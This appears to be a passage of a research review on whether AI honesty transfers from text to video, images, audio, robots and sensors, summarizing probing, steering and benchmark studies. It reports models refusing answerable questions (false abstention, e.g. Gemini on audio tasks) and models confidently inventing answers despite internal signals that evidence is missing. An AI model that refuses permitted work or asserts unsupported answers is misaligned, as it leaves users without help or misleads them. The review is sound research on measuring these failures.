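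p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w gives a weight to each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for impossible questions and close to 0 for ordinary ones.

They then tested the probe, without further training, on pairs with the same question but different videos, one showing the outcome and the other ending too early. The probe can't have learned what an incomplete video looks like from the training pairs, because each pair used a single video. It also can't rely on odd wording in the test pairs, since the question doesn't change. If the probe still gives the incomplete video a higher p, the two kinds of problem must affect the model's activity in a similar way.

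The table shows the results as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a false premise | Videos that end early | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Videos that end early | Questions with a false premise | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Questions about unobservable details | Hidden outcomes | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Hidden outcomes | Questions about unobservable details | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

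A probe could score well just by detecting that the model was about to decline to answer. Pramono and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway, along with the answerable cases paired with them. The scores for Qwen3-VL-8B fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.83. Gemma's ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 and LLaVA's from 0.81 to 1.00. This is the best evidence in the study that models' internal states encode a problem that their answers don't mention.

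The scores are probably too high, because the researchers tried every layer and reported the one that did best on the test data. The answerable and unanswerable cases in each set are so distinct that a probe trained and tested on the same set separates them perfectly from the first layer. With groups that distinct, even an arbitrary direction might rank one above the other, and trying dozens of layers makes this more likely. Still, picking the best layer doesn't guarantee a high score, since LLaVA's best was only 0.52 when the probe was trained on videos that end early and tested on questions about unobservable details.

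In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on false premises scored 0.86 on hidden outcomes but 0.57 on questions about unobservable details. False premises and unobservable details both make a question unanswerable through its wording, whereas hidden outcomes do so through the video. A probe that had found a general signal for insufficient evidence should have transferred between the two kinds of wording at least as well as it did from wording to video.

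The signal also seems weaker when the missing evidence is less obvious. Using a simpler classifier, which assigns each case to the group with the closer average, Pramono and colleagues caught 89% of the cases where the outcome was behind a wall, 34% of those at a tunnel exit and 7% of those with tumbling dice. A model may well register a wall but not that a die is still rolling when the video stops.

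All the videos came from a physics simulator, and all three models are small. The large commercial models that responded well to a one-sentence instruction are closed, so outside researchers can't probe them to check whether the same explanation applies.

### Failures of seeing and failures of knowing

Hong and Quan's caution about their blank-image probes applies here too, because the difference a probe finds may not affect whether the model answers.

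In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models factual questions about pictured celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, among other things, then ran further tests to sort the errors. They counted an error as a failure of recognition if the model couldn't confirm what the picture showed, or also said yes to any of three wrong names. If the model did recognize the subject, they named it and asked the question again. A correct answer this time meant that the model knew the fact but hadn't recalled it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggested that it didn't know the fact.

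In most cases, the most common outcome was that the model didn't know the fact, which happened on 51–64% of the plant and animal questions and about 37% of the others. Text training could carry over to these questions by teaching a model that it doesn't know where a moth lives, whether the moth is pictured or named. Recognition failed on 6–26% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, and text training helps less with those.

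The researchers also blurred and otherwise degraded pictures until the models stopped recognizing them. They then trained probes to predict each outcome before the model began its answer. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, scaled from 0 to 100. Unlike AUROC, this measure has no fixed score for guessing, so each result needs its own baseline.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Best probe | Random guessing |
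|---|---|---|
| Things the model recognized or didn't | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded pictures or unfamiliar things | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answers about recognized things | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Facts the model failed to recall or didn't know | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe scored 97.0 on the backbone's activity at the last image position. This is less impressive than it looks, because the probe only had to tell artificially damaged pictures from clean ones. At the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the score was 61.6, so much of the information about the damage had not reached that point in a form this kind of probe could read. The earlier table of possible failures is therefore too simple in treating the backbone as one place to probe. A backbone can register a poor picture in one place while the part of the computation that starts the answer has little access to it.

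The result for right and wrong answers is more relevant to honesty. The probability that the models gave to their own answers predicted which were right barely better than guessing, scoring 30.0 against 29.6. The probe did much better, but it had been trained on labelled examples, and a classifier trained in the same way on the models' word probabilities scored 53.6. The probe still beat that classifier, which suggests that the models had some information about their likely accuracy that their confidence didn't reflect. That information may have come largely from the question, since some kinds of fact are harder than others.

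Vo and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to distinguish facts a model doesn't know from facts it knows but fails to recall, and the table supports this conclusion. A model explaining its own mistake would have the same difficulty. It might learn to say that a picture is too blurred, but it would have a much weaker basis for saying whether it had ever known the fact.

### Probing for mirages when an image is present

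Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for a different hidden failure, in which a model receives an image but may answer as it would have without one. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image a mirage if it matched the answer given without it and used similar words. They labelled it as based on the image if the model had objected when the image was missing. They left out cases where the model invented an answer without the image but gave a different one with it.

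GPT-4o mini rephrased each question four times so that the topic would not reveal the label. Only pairs of phrasings that produced opposite labels for the same image were kept. The table shows the accuracy of simple probes on three benchmarks combined, where chance is 50%. A second classifier received only the text of the response.

| Model | Probe on internal activity | Classifier using only the words |
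|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.2% | 52.2% |

The probes beat the word classifier by 7 to 9 points, so they probably detected slightly more than vocabulary. When the researchers trained on all their examples instead of matched pairs, the word classifier did better than these probes. Probes that compared activity with and without the image scored much higher, at 92% and 77%, but their task was easier because the model's behaviour without the image determines the label.

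The labels are uncertain because a model that reads a scan correctly will still be labelled as producing a mirage if it could also have guessed the answer from the question. The researchers took most of their readings from the finished response, so the probes may reflect what the model had already written. They describe their main result as correlational.

In a minor result that helps locate the problem, they found a detectable signal only in the backbone, not in the image encoder or the projector. This is what one would expect if mirages depend on how the backbone uses an image rather than on what the encoder passes to it. The backbone is the part that text training can change.

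The researchers also measured how much a question's wording raised the probability that Ovis2.5-2B assigned to the correct answer, compared with just asking "What is the answer?" The wording helped on the two sets of exam questions but slightly hurt on the radiology questions. Mirages were still common on the radiology questions, and the probes usually worked best there. This is the main evidence for the researchers' hypothesis that there are two kinds of mirage, but a difference between benchmarks could have many other causes.

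### Steering with a direction learned from text

If a model never uses the information that a probe finds, changing that information should have no effect on its answers. Pramono and colleagues tested this by steering. They averaged the model's activity over unanswerable cases, subtracted its average over answerable ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1:

v = (mean for unanswerable − mean for answerable) / length of the difference.

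To steer Qwen3-VL-8B, they changed its activity h at layer 20 to

h′ = h + αv

at every position while it read the prompt and wrote its answer. The number α sets the strength of the push. They added the direction on answerable cases, to see if the model would start declining, and subtracted it on unanswerable ones, to see if it would stop.

The table shows the results when the direction learned from impossible questions was applied to videos, with α set to 10 and a prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know". Each row is based on 50 pairs of cases.

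| Direction learned from | Applied to | Abstention on answerable cases, before → after adding | Abstention on unanswerable cases, before → after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobservable details | Videos that end early | 18% → 100% | 76% → 4% |
| Unobservable details | Hidden outcomes | 0% → 48% | 46% → 14% |
| False premises | Videos that end early | 18% → 96% | 76% → 18% |
| False premises | Hidden outcomes | 0% → 4% | 46% → 28% |

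A direction learned from wording can therefore change whether a model declines a question because of what a video shows. The effect also grew steadily with steering strength. In the first row, abstention on answerable cases rose from 18% at α = 0 to 46% at α = 2, 80% at α = 5 and 100% at α = 10. A sudden change would have been more likely if steering had just broken the model.

These results answer part of the objection to probes. Subtracting the direction removed abstentions the model would otherwise have made, which suggests that the direction affects a process the model normally uses. But Pramono and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to this direction. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge.

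This alternative is worth taking seriously because the video showed the answer every time steering made the model abstain. A direction that just made the model reluctant to answer would produce the same results, and so would one that made it wrongly treat the evidence as missing.

Distinguishing these explanations would require adding the direction in both answerable and unanswerable cases and checking whether the model got better at telling them apart. Adding the direction raised false abstention from 11% to 54%, on average across all eight combinations tested. Correct abstention started at 67%, and would have to rise above 96% for the model to have become better at telling the cases apart, by the d′ measure used earlier for "none of the above" answers. Without a measurement of correct abstention after steering, the experiment can't show that steering makes a model more honest.

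The direction may also partly reflect an upcoming refusal. In the original evaluation, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 63% of the false-premise questions without being told that it could. An average over those cases therefore partly captures the model's state before it declines, and adding it back would cause more declining. This explanation works less well for questions about unobservable details, since the model declined only 23% of those and they produced the stronger direction. A cleaner experiment would compute the direction only from unanswerable cases that the model answered, as the researchers did for their probes.

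### A block that depends on the prompt

Adding the direction had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B when the prompt left out the sentence that allowed "I don't know". Abstention on answerable cases rose from 0% to 1%, compared with a rise from 11% to 54% when the prompt included the sentence. Subtracting the direction still reduced abstention on unanswerable cases, from 10% to 4%. The directions computed with and without the sentence were nearly identical. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the model represents missing evidence under both prompts, but that the prompt without the sentence keeps it from declining to answer.

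Honesty training in text might carry over well if the model's openness is blocked in the late stages that produce every answer. Such a block would affect text and video alike, so removing it with text examples could make the model more open about both. In Gemma, steering worked best at layer 35 and had no effect at layer 17, which is consistent with a late block.

In Qwen, however, the steering direction may only have made the model more likely to use a reply already in the prompt. The added sentence contained the exact words "I don't know", while the ordinary prompt included an instruction to provide a final answer for controlling a robot. The block also varies between models. Without the sentence, steering raised abstention on answerable cases from 3% to 17% in Gemma and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA, where the sentence made hardly any difference.

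Even Qwen's response to the sentence varied between tests. In the steering experiment, with the sentence in the prompt, it declined 76% of the questions about videos that end early. Pramono and colleagues later retested it on the corrected benchmark with the same sentence, but with fewer frames and less compression of the model's weights, and it declined 7.8%. They did not repeat the steering on the corrected cases. They think the corrections wouldn't matter for steering, but such a large change in the baseline makes it hard to be sure.

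It is therefore plausible that models register insufficient evidence without reporting it when an outcome is hidden, but this is not well established for less obvious gaps. Some of the strongest support still comes from behaviour, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's selective response to a one-sentence instruction. Steering experiments have not yet shown a similarly selective effect.

### Other concepts that cross between text and images

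If most other concepts learned from text also worked on images, it would be surprising for uncertainty not to. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took directions from text-only backbones and added them to the vision-language models built on those backbones. To get the direction for counting, for example, they averaged the activity at words related to counting and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences.

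The best direction raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial relations from 76.0% to 83.3%, and the best gain in counting was 3.3 points. Each task had 150 test questions, so these gains amount to 11 and 5 more correct answers. The method also improved accuracy on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points. The largest gain was on counting simple rendered shapes, where Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0%.

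The researchers computed these directions from backbones that had no image training, so image training must have left some of what the models learned from text usable. This is evidence against the worry that it erases earlier habits. But on spatial relations, steering PaliGemma2-3B only at the prompt's words worked better than steering it only at the image, so some of the improvement may come from how the model handles the question. Gan and colleagues measured accuracy, and a model that counts better isn't necessarily more willing to admit when it can't count.

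In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed directions for six emotions, once from stories and once from pictures. They then added these directions at the image positions while three models processed images of faces. The story directions changed how the models interpreted the faces about as much as the picture directions did, while random directions had almost no effect. The steering was also quite specific. In one test on Qwen3-VL, it changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces on average but the predicted gender for only 2%.

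The directions from stories and pictures had a low cosine similarity, between 0.15 and 0.31 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated). In Qwen3-VL-8B, the directions for hidden outcomes and for unobservable details had a similarity of 0.25. That low figure alone is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty about text and uncertainty about video are unrelated.

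Xing and colleagues also removed the emotion directions from the models' activity, which impaired emotion recognition much more than removing random directions did. Removing a direction tests whether the models rely on it in normal use, which adding one can't show. The same test on the direction for missing evidence would be a much better answer to the objection that probes find information the models don't use. If models rely on that direction, removing it should make them decline fewer unanswerable questions without changing their other answers.

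Some models generate both text and images, so researchers can test transfer from text to images and from images to text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested three such models on eight concepts, using 100 pairs of sentences or images for each concept. In the middle layers of UniAR, the most successful model, directions from text were on average 84% as effective at steering images as directions from images. In the same layers, directions from images were on average 74% as effective at steering text as directions from text.

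The transfer depended heavily on the concept. It was nearly complete for emotion and almost absent for left and right. Size transferred well from text to images but poorly from images to text. Success with one concept is therefore weak evidence about another, and uncertainty was not among the eight concepts tested. Zeng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which facts edited in text mostly did not appear in generated images.

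A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to honesty. The researchers computed a direction from low- and high-resolution images and added it to UniAR while the model wrote text. When pushed towards low resolution, the model wrote less, used words like "blurry" and sometimes expressed confusion. This suggests that poor image quality may be linked to expressions of doubt inside this model. However, the researchers inspected these outputs by eye and didn't measure how often the confusion appeared. The model also had no blurred picture to report on, so its expressions of doubt weren't an honest response to evidence.

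## Evidence from sound, robots and sensors

Speech is easier to match with text than a photograph is, because a transcript keeps almost all of the words. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that answer written questions about a recording. In the first, a speech model, Qwen2-Audio-7B, takes in the sound directly. In the second, Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribes the recording, and a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the transcript. If the text model declines a question that the recording doesn't answer, but the speech model invents an answer, honesty in text may have failed to carry over to sound.

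The first test used synthetic speech and unanswerable questions that a model wrote and people checked. The second used recordings of 40 people reading aloud and questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose writers made the unanswerable questions look answerable. In both tests, the prompt specified what the systems should reply if the audio didn't contain the answer.

| Test | System | Invented an answer to unanswerable questions | False abstention |
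|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech | Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 61.7% |
| Synthetic speech | Transcript pipeline | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Human speech, harder questions | Qwen2-Audio | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| Human speech, harder questions | Transcript pipeline | 67.7% | 11.3% |

The pipeline appeared honest on the first test and the speech model appeared much worse, since Qwen2-Audio avoided inventing answers largely by refusing everything. The pipeline's advantage disappeared on the second test, so the first result is not enough to conclude that the recordings contain the information needed to know when to decline and that the speech model fails to use it.

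### Separating the voice from the questions

The two tests used different voices and different questions, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference in results. Nesterenko and colleagues therefore took 214 of the harder questions and asked each one about both a synthetic and a human recording of the same passage. The table shows how often the systems invented answers to the unanswerable questions, alongside the result from the first test.

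| System | Easier questions, synthetic voice | Harder questions, synthetic voice | Harder questions, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Transcript pipeline | 2.5% | 11.1% | 65.9% |

Harder questions account for the whole increase in Qwen2-Audio, and the voice made no reliable difference. In the pipeline, almost all of the increase came with the human voice. (The change from easier to harder questions also involved different passages and shorter recordings, so that step is less well controlled.)

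The first test would have been misleading because it used synthetic speech, which Whisper transcribes easily. With human readers, Whisper made more mistakes, such as transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario", and the text model then invented answers to about two thirds of the unanswerable questions. A researcher who used that result as the text baseline would conclude that there was little honesty to carry over.

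However, the text model could decline hard questions when it had a good transcript. It invented answers to only 11.1% of them with the synthetic recordings. Transcription errors apparently made it more likely to answer with less information, much as noise did with the photographs in MoHoBench. The size of the effect is surprising, because the pipeline's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 15 points. Nesterenko and colleagues did not test the text model on the original written passages, which would have shown how honest it is with error-free text.

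The gap between the two systems is still large on the synthetic recordings, at 78.6% against 11.1% on identical questions. The systems use different language models, which may explain some of what looks like a failure of carry-over. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2-Audio's backbone as Qwen-7B, which is older than the pipeline's Qwen2.5-7B. Giving the transcripts to Qwen2-Audio itself would be a fairer comparison.

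On the human recordings, Qwen2-Audio declined 30% of the unanswerable questions and under 1% of the answerable ones, for a d′ of about 1.9. The pipeline declined 32% and 11%, for a d′ of about 0.8. Qwen2-Audio was therefore better at telling the two kinds of question apart, although its false abstention rate reflects only one declined question out of 141. On the first test, where it invented far fewer answers, its d′ was only about 0.6. Nesterenko and colleagues argue that the instruction to abstain makes a system decline indiscriminately, which fits Qwen2-Audio's behaviour on the first test much better than on the human recordings.

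### Consistent inventions

A common way to detect uncertainty in a text model is to ask it the same question several times. One measure based on this method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. Nesterenko and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 235 unanswerable questions and tested whether semantic entropy could predict which questions the model would answer anyway. Its AUROC was 0.506, where 0.5 is chance.

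On 92% of the questions, all ten samples received the same verdict, usually because the model invented an answer every time. A model that declined every time would be just as consistent, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether a model is declining or inventing answers.

A probe on the model's activity before it began to answer did better, with an AUROC of 0.773. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.67 to 0.86, because the model tended to decline only 25 of the 235 questions. The score is also the best of 16 combinations of layer and position, though several others scored between 0.73 and 0.77. Probes at the audio positions did no better than chance. The useful signal seems to appear only after the model has processed the question, and the probe may partly be detecting the kinds of question that Qwen2-Audio tends to decline.

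### Speech, sounds and music

MISHAP-Bench tests ten models on 3,000 clips of speech, environmental sound and music. Each of its 12,000 questions contains a trap. Some ask about things that aren't in the clip, such as the number of cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Others ask for facts that no one could learn from the clip, such as which microphone recorded the sound of breaking glass. A judge model accepts a correction or an admission of ignorance and counts unsupported claims as hallucinations.

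Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest overall hallucination rates, at 36.1% and 36.5%. The table shows the rates for three models by type of sound.

| Model | Music | Environmental sound | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.6% | 33.0% | 27.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.4% | 52.0% | 33.1% |
| MiMo-Audio | 86.0% | 72.4% | 66.1% |

All ten models hallucinated most about music and least about speech. One explanation is that speech is closest to text, so habits learned from text apply to it most easily. Similarly, models refused harmful words in a picture more often than harmful scenes. But the hallucination questions aren't matched across speech, environmental sound and music. When the questions were about facts beyond the recording, nine of the ten models hallucinated more about speech than about environmental sound.

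Soi and colleagues also show why it matters whether a benchmark scores honesty or correctness. They had people assess responses from two earlier benchmarks, and the people found far less hallucination than the benchmarks' own scoring methods did. Some of the responses that only the scoring methods counted as hallucinations were honest replies in which a model admitted uncertainty or rejected a misleading premise.

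Like MoHoBench, MISHAP-Bench has no ordinary questions, so it can't show when a model declines a question it should have answered. On speech and environmental sound, Qwen2.5-Omni declined about three quarters of the questions about outside facts.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, do measure false abstention. Most of their 5,720 questions have a clear answer, such as whether two speakers talk at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused answerable questions across most tasks, and Qwen2-Audio often refused to count words or compare speaking speeds. Gemini correctly answered only 9.8% of the questions about overlapping speakers, while random yes-or-no guessing would get about half right.

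Gemini refused often but was still unreliable on invalid questions. When asked what a man or woman said in a recording that had no such speaker, it responded correctly only 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o-Audio and 82.6% for Kimi-Audio. The low scores and the wide gap between models might partly reflect how the researchers ran the models or interpreted their replies.

Zhao and colleagues classify false refusals as a form of hallucination, but a refusal can be honest if the model can't hear the answer.

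### Asking a speaker to repeat

Someone who misses a word can ask to hear it again. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do the same when noise covered the words containing the answer. In one recording, a speaker names Boston as a favourite city. When noise covered "Boston", all the models shown in the paper's example named some other city, much as models in TRAPSBench invented outcomes that a video didn't show.

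The researchers used one set of short conversations and one of longer recordings. They gave a reply 1 point for identifying what was missing and asking for clarification, half a point for a general refusal and nothing otherwise. The table shows the average on a scale of 0 to 100 (the repair score), along with accuracy when the answer was audible.

| Model | Accuracy, short | Repair score, short | Accuracy, long | Repair score, long |
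|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0 | 65.7% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4 | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8% | 14.2 | 39.5% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0 | 53.5% | 5.4 |

The repair score understates honesty, because "I can't tell from this recording" is an honest reply but earns only half a point. GPT-4o declined to answer about 51% of the time on the short conversations if all its points came from such replies, or about 25% if they all came from requests for clarification. Half-point replies don't explain Qwen2.5-Omni's low score, because it declined at most 2% of the time on the short conversations, though it answered most of the audible questions correctly.

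Covering up a longer stretch of sound around the answer made most models noticeably better at recognizing that something was missing. This suggests that they often miss small gaps, a problem that telling them to be honest would not fix.

Huang and colleagues also had the models transcribe the recording before answering. If the models had strong honesty in text but struggled to apply it to sound, this should have helped a lot. It helped a few models modestly, while others changed little or did slightly worse. But a model that writes its own transcript may fill a gap in the recording with a likely word and then treat that word as evidence. A better test would supply an accurate transcript with the missing words marked.

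### Which methods survive the move from text?

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) applied five methods for estimating a text model's uncertainty to three audio models. Two of the methods are forms of semantic entropy. A third, P(True), uses the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. The other two use the probabilities of the words in sampled answers, one with an adjustment for length and one without.

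The table gives the average AUROC, calculated from the paper's results, for separating right answers from wrong ones. The general tests cover speech, sounds and music, and the honesty tests cover unanswerable questions and sounds that aren't there.

| Method | General tests | Honesty tests | Range on honesty tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy over answer options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70–0.82 |
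| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.44–0.89 |
| Word probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62–0.81 |
| Word probabilities | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.81 |

The ranking of methods becomes unstable on the honesty tests, as Kuan and colleagues emphasize, but semantic entropy performed well on both kinds of test, and P(True) was by far the least stable. With Audio Flamingo 3, P(True) scored 0.89 on unanswerable questions and 0.44 on absent sounds, so on the second test the model was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

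This result for semantic entropy is compatible with the chance-level result from Nesterenko and colleagues. Kuan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and included answerable ones, so wrong answers could come from uncertainty between options. Nesterenko and colleagues tried to predict which unanswerable questions a model would answer, and their model was rarely uncertain. Semantic entropy therefore seems to work for detecting uncertain answers about sound, but it can miss the confidently invented answers that matter most for honesty.

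Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, found that the probability of the most likely first token works at least as well as semantic entropy for multiple-choice questions and takes less computation. In this format, the first token is normally the letter of the answer. The method's average AUROC across four models and five benchmarks was 0.740, compared with 0.708 for semantic entropy from ten samples. The first token was less informative when models answered in their own words. For those answers, semantic entropy scored 0.697 and the most uncertain token anywhere in the answer scored 0.694.

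Their results also show how easily a test's format can make a model look dishonest. One benchmark always puts the option to abstain last, as option E. Audio Flamingo 3 chose correctly 19.7% of the time when the right answer was E and 54.5% when it was in another position. Kuan and colleagues had reported 18% accuracy for this model on the same benchmark, and much of that apparent failure to abstain may have come from a bias against choosing E.

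Grace and Wang then removed the audio and kept the question and the answer options. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points. Semantic entropy rose by only about a quarter, and the AUROC of first-token probability fell by 0.108. Without a recording, the models became a little less certain, and their certainty became a worse guide to which answers were right. This resembles the mirage results for images.

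In a final experiment, they showed the models their own uncertainty scores and invited them to revise their answers. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, and by up to 24 when the models reasoned first. Evidently, a model can contain a usable signal of uncertainty and still be unable to act on that signal when it appears in the prompt. Both studies measure only how well a score ranks answers, so they don't show whether audio models are well calibrated.

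Soi and colleagues tested methods that try to prevent hallucinations. All four calculate the model's scores for the next token twice, under normal and altered conditions, and combine them as

adjusted scores = γ × normal scores − δ × altered scores,

where γ and δ set the weights. If the altered condition is the absence of audio, words that the model would have produced anyway lose ground to words that depend on the recording. The table shows overall hallucination rates.

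| Altered condition | Developed for | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary answers) | – | 36.1% | 50.5% | 74.8% |
| No audio | Sound | 35.9% | 32.8% | 56.0% |
| Noisy audio | Images | 38.3% | 49.3% | 74.5% |
| Told to ignore the audio, at uncertain words only | Text | 35.7% | 51.3% | 75.3% |
| Predictions from an earlier layer | Text | 38.5% | 45.9% | 76.7% |

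Only the method developed for sound reduced hallucination in all eight models that the researchers could test. Both methods developed for text increased false claims about the contents of speech recordings in every model. One of these acts at words where the model's confidence is low, so it would miss many false claims if audio models often make them with high confidence.

### Robots that answer questions

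*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a user who asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot hasn't been in the bathroom but replies that the floor is dry, and the user could slip.

The researchers asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot and found that 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked necessary information. They then built a benchmark with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and 1,636 that it can answer from video of a home. People declined 91.2% of the questions that should be declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, declined 42.8%, GPT-5 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.0%. A warning about wrong answers greatly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention in the document tests described earlier, so its low score here may depend heavily on the prompt.

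Gemini declined to answer 86% of questions about information the video couldn't provide, such as who put a vase on a table, but only 4% of questions about "the white cabinet" in a room with several. Describing one of the cabinets would be incomplete but not dishonest, provided the model made clear which one it meant. The benchmark also includes matters of taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful, and people declined only 75% of those questions.

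Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B that it could abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 29% to 76%. But precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct, fell from 77% to 57%. Because the test had equal numbers of questions where the model should and shouldn't abstain, its rate of false abstention must have risen from about 9% to 58%. The model became slightly worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, with d′ falling from 0.8 to 0.5.

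Fine-tuning looked much less successful after Wu and colleagues removed the pictures. The table shows how often each version correctly chose between answering and abstaining.

| Version | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the right images | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuned with random images | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned without images | 86.5% |
| Simple classifier using word frequencies | 85.9% |

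The version trained without images could score highly without judging what the robot had seen, so it doesn't settle whether text-only honesty training carries over. A classifier that only weighs the words in a question did almost as well, and words such as "who" and "design" were strong clues. The fine-tuned models also gave the same response to a question in different homes, even when only one of the homes contained the answer. He and Chen filtered their benchmark's questions to avoid this problem.

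An unclear question can also affect what a robot does. Wu and colleagues gave a navigation system questions it should decline in place of clear ones. The system then reached the intended place in 61% of cases, down from 77%, and processed about 43% more video frames. Some robots stopped too early and others kept searching. A robot that recognized an unanswerable question before setting off would avoid the wasted search.

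### Confidence in a robot's movements

Robot control models, often called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested whether such a model's confidence gives warning that it is about to fail. OpenVLA-7B produces each movement as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the action. Godwin defined confidence as the average probability of the seven chosen tokens:

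c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7.

The original model failed 42 of 100 simulated household tasks. Its confidence, measured by the least certain of the seven tokens instead of their average, didn't predict which tasks it would fail (AUROC 0.449, where 0.5 is chance). This is unsurprising, because the model learned by imitating demonstrations, which doesn't teach it to recognize its own failures.

Godwin then trained it on pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task. With c⁺ for confidence in the successful attempt and c⁻ for confidence in the failed one, the loss is

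[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]².

This reaches zero once confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful attempt. Training raised the AUROC to 0.733 on the same measure of confidence and to 0.739 on the seven-token average. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, which could be due to chance. A linear probe on the unchanged model scored 0.644, but the test was too small to establish that training the model was better. The probe also has the advantage of not changing the robot's movements.

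Other work on robot confidence also relies on calculated scores. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports miscalibration and proposes using several versions of the instruction and rescaling the confidence for each dimension of movement. *VLAConf* (2026) calculates a separate score from what the robot has observed so far and converts it into a probability of success. These methods could make robots safer, but they provide little evidence on whether honesty training carries over, since a probability attached to a gripper movement isn't a statement about what the robot knows. A more direct test would be to ask the robot in words how likely it is to succeed, before and after honesty training in text.

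### Phones and wearable sensors

There is little evidence on other sensors. The most relevant study, *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 14,922 explanations that three language models gave for unusual days in the lives of US college students. The models received data from phones and other devices on things such as sleep, activity and mood.

The models often described the change correctly but then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. A drop in someone's step count could result from any of these, or from leaving their phone at home. Giving the models more data did not reliably reduce the unsupported claims. Instructing them to stay within the evidence and acknowledge gaps helped, but the effect varied between models and did not eliminate the problem.

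At least two of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, accept only text, so the sensor data must have reached them in written form. Their overreach can't have come from trouble reading an unfamiliar kind of signal. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), a survey, lists reducing hallucinations in models that take in raw sensor readings as future work. It also notes a shortage of large datasets that pair sensor readings with text, which any matched comparison would need.
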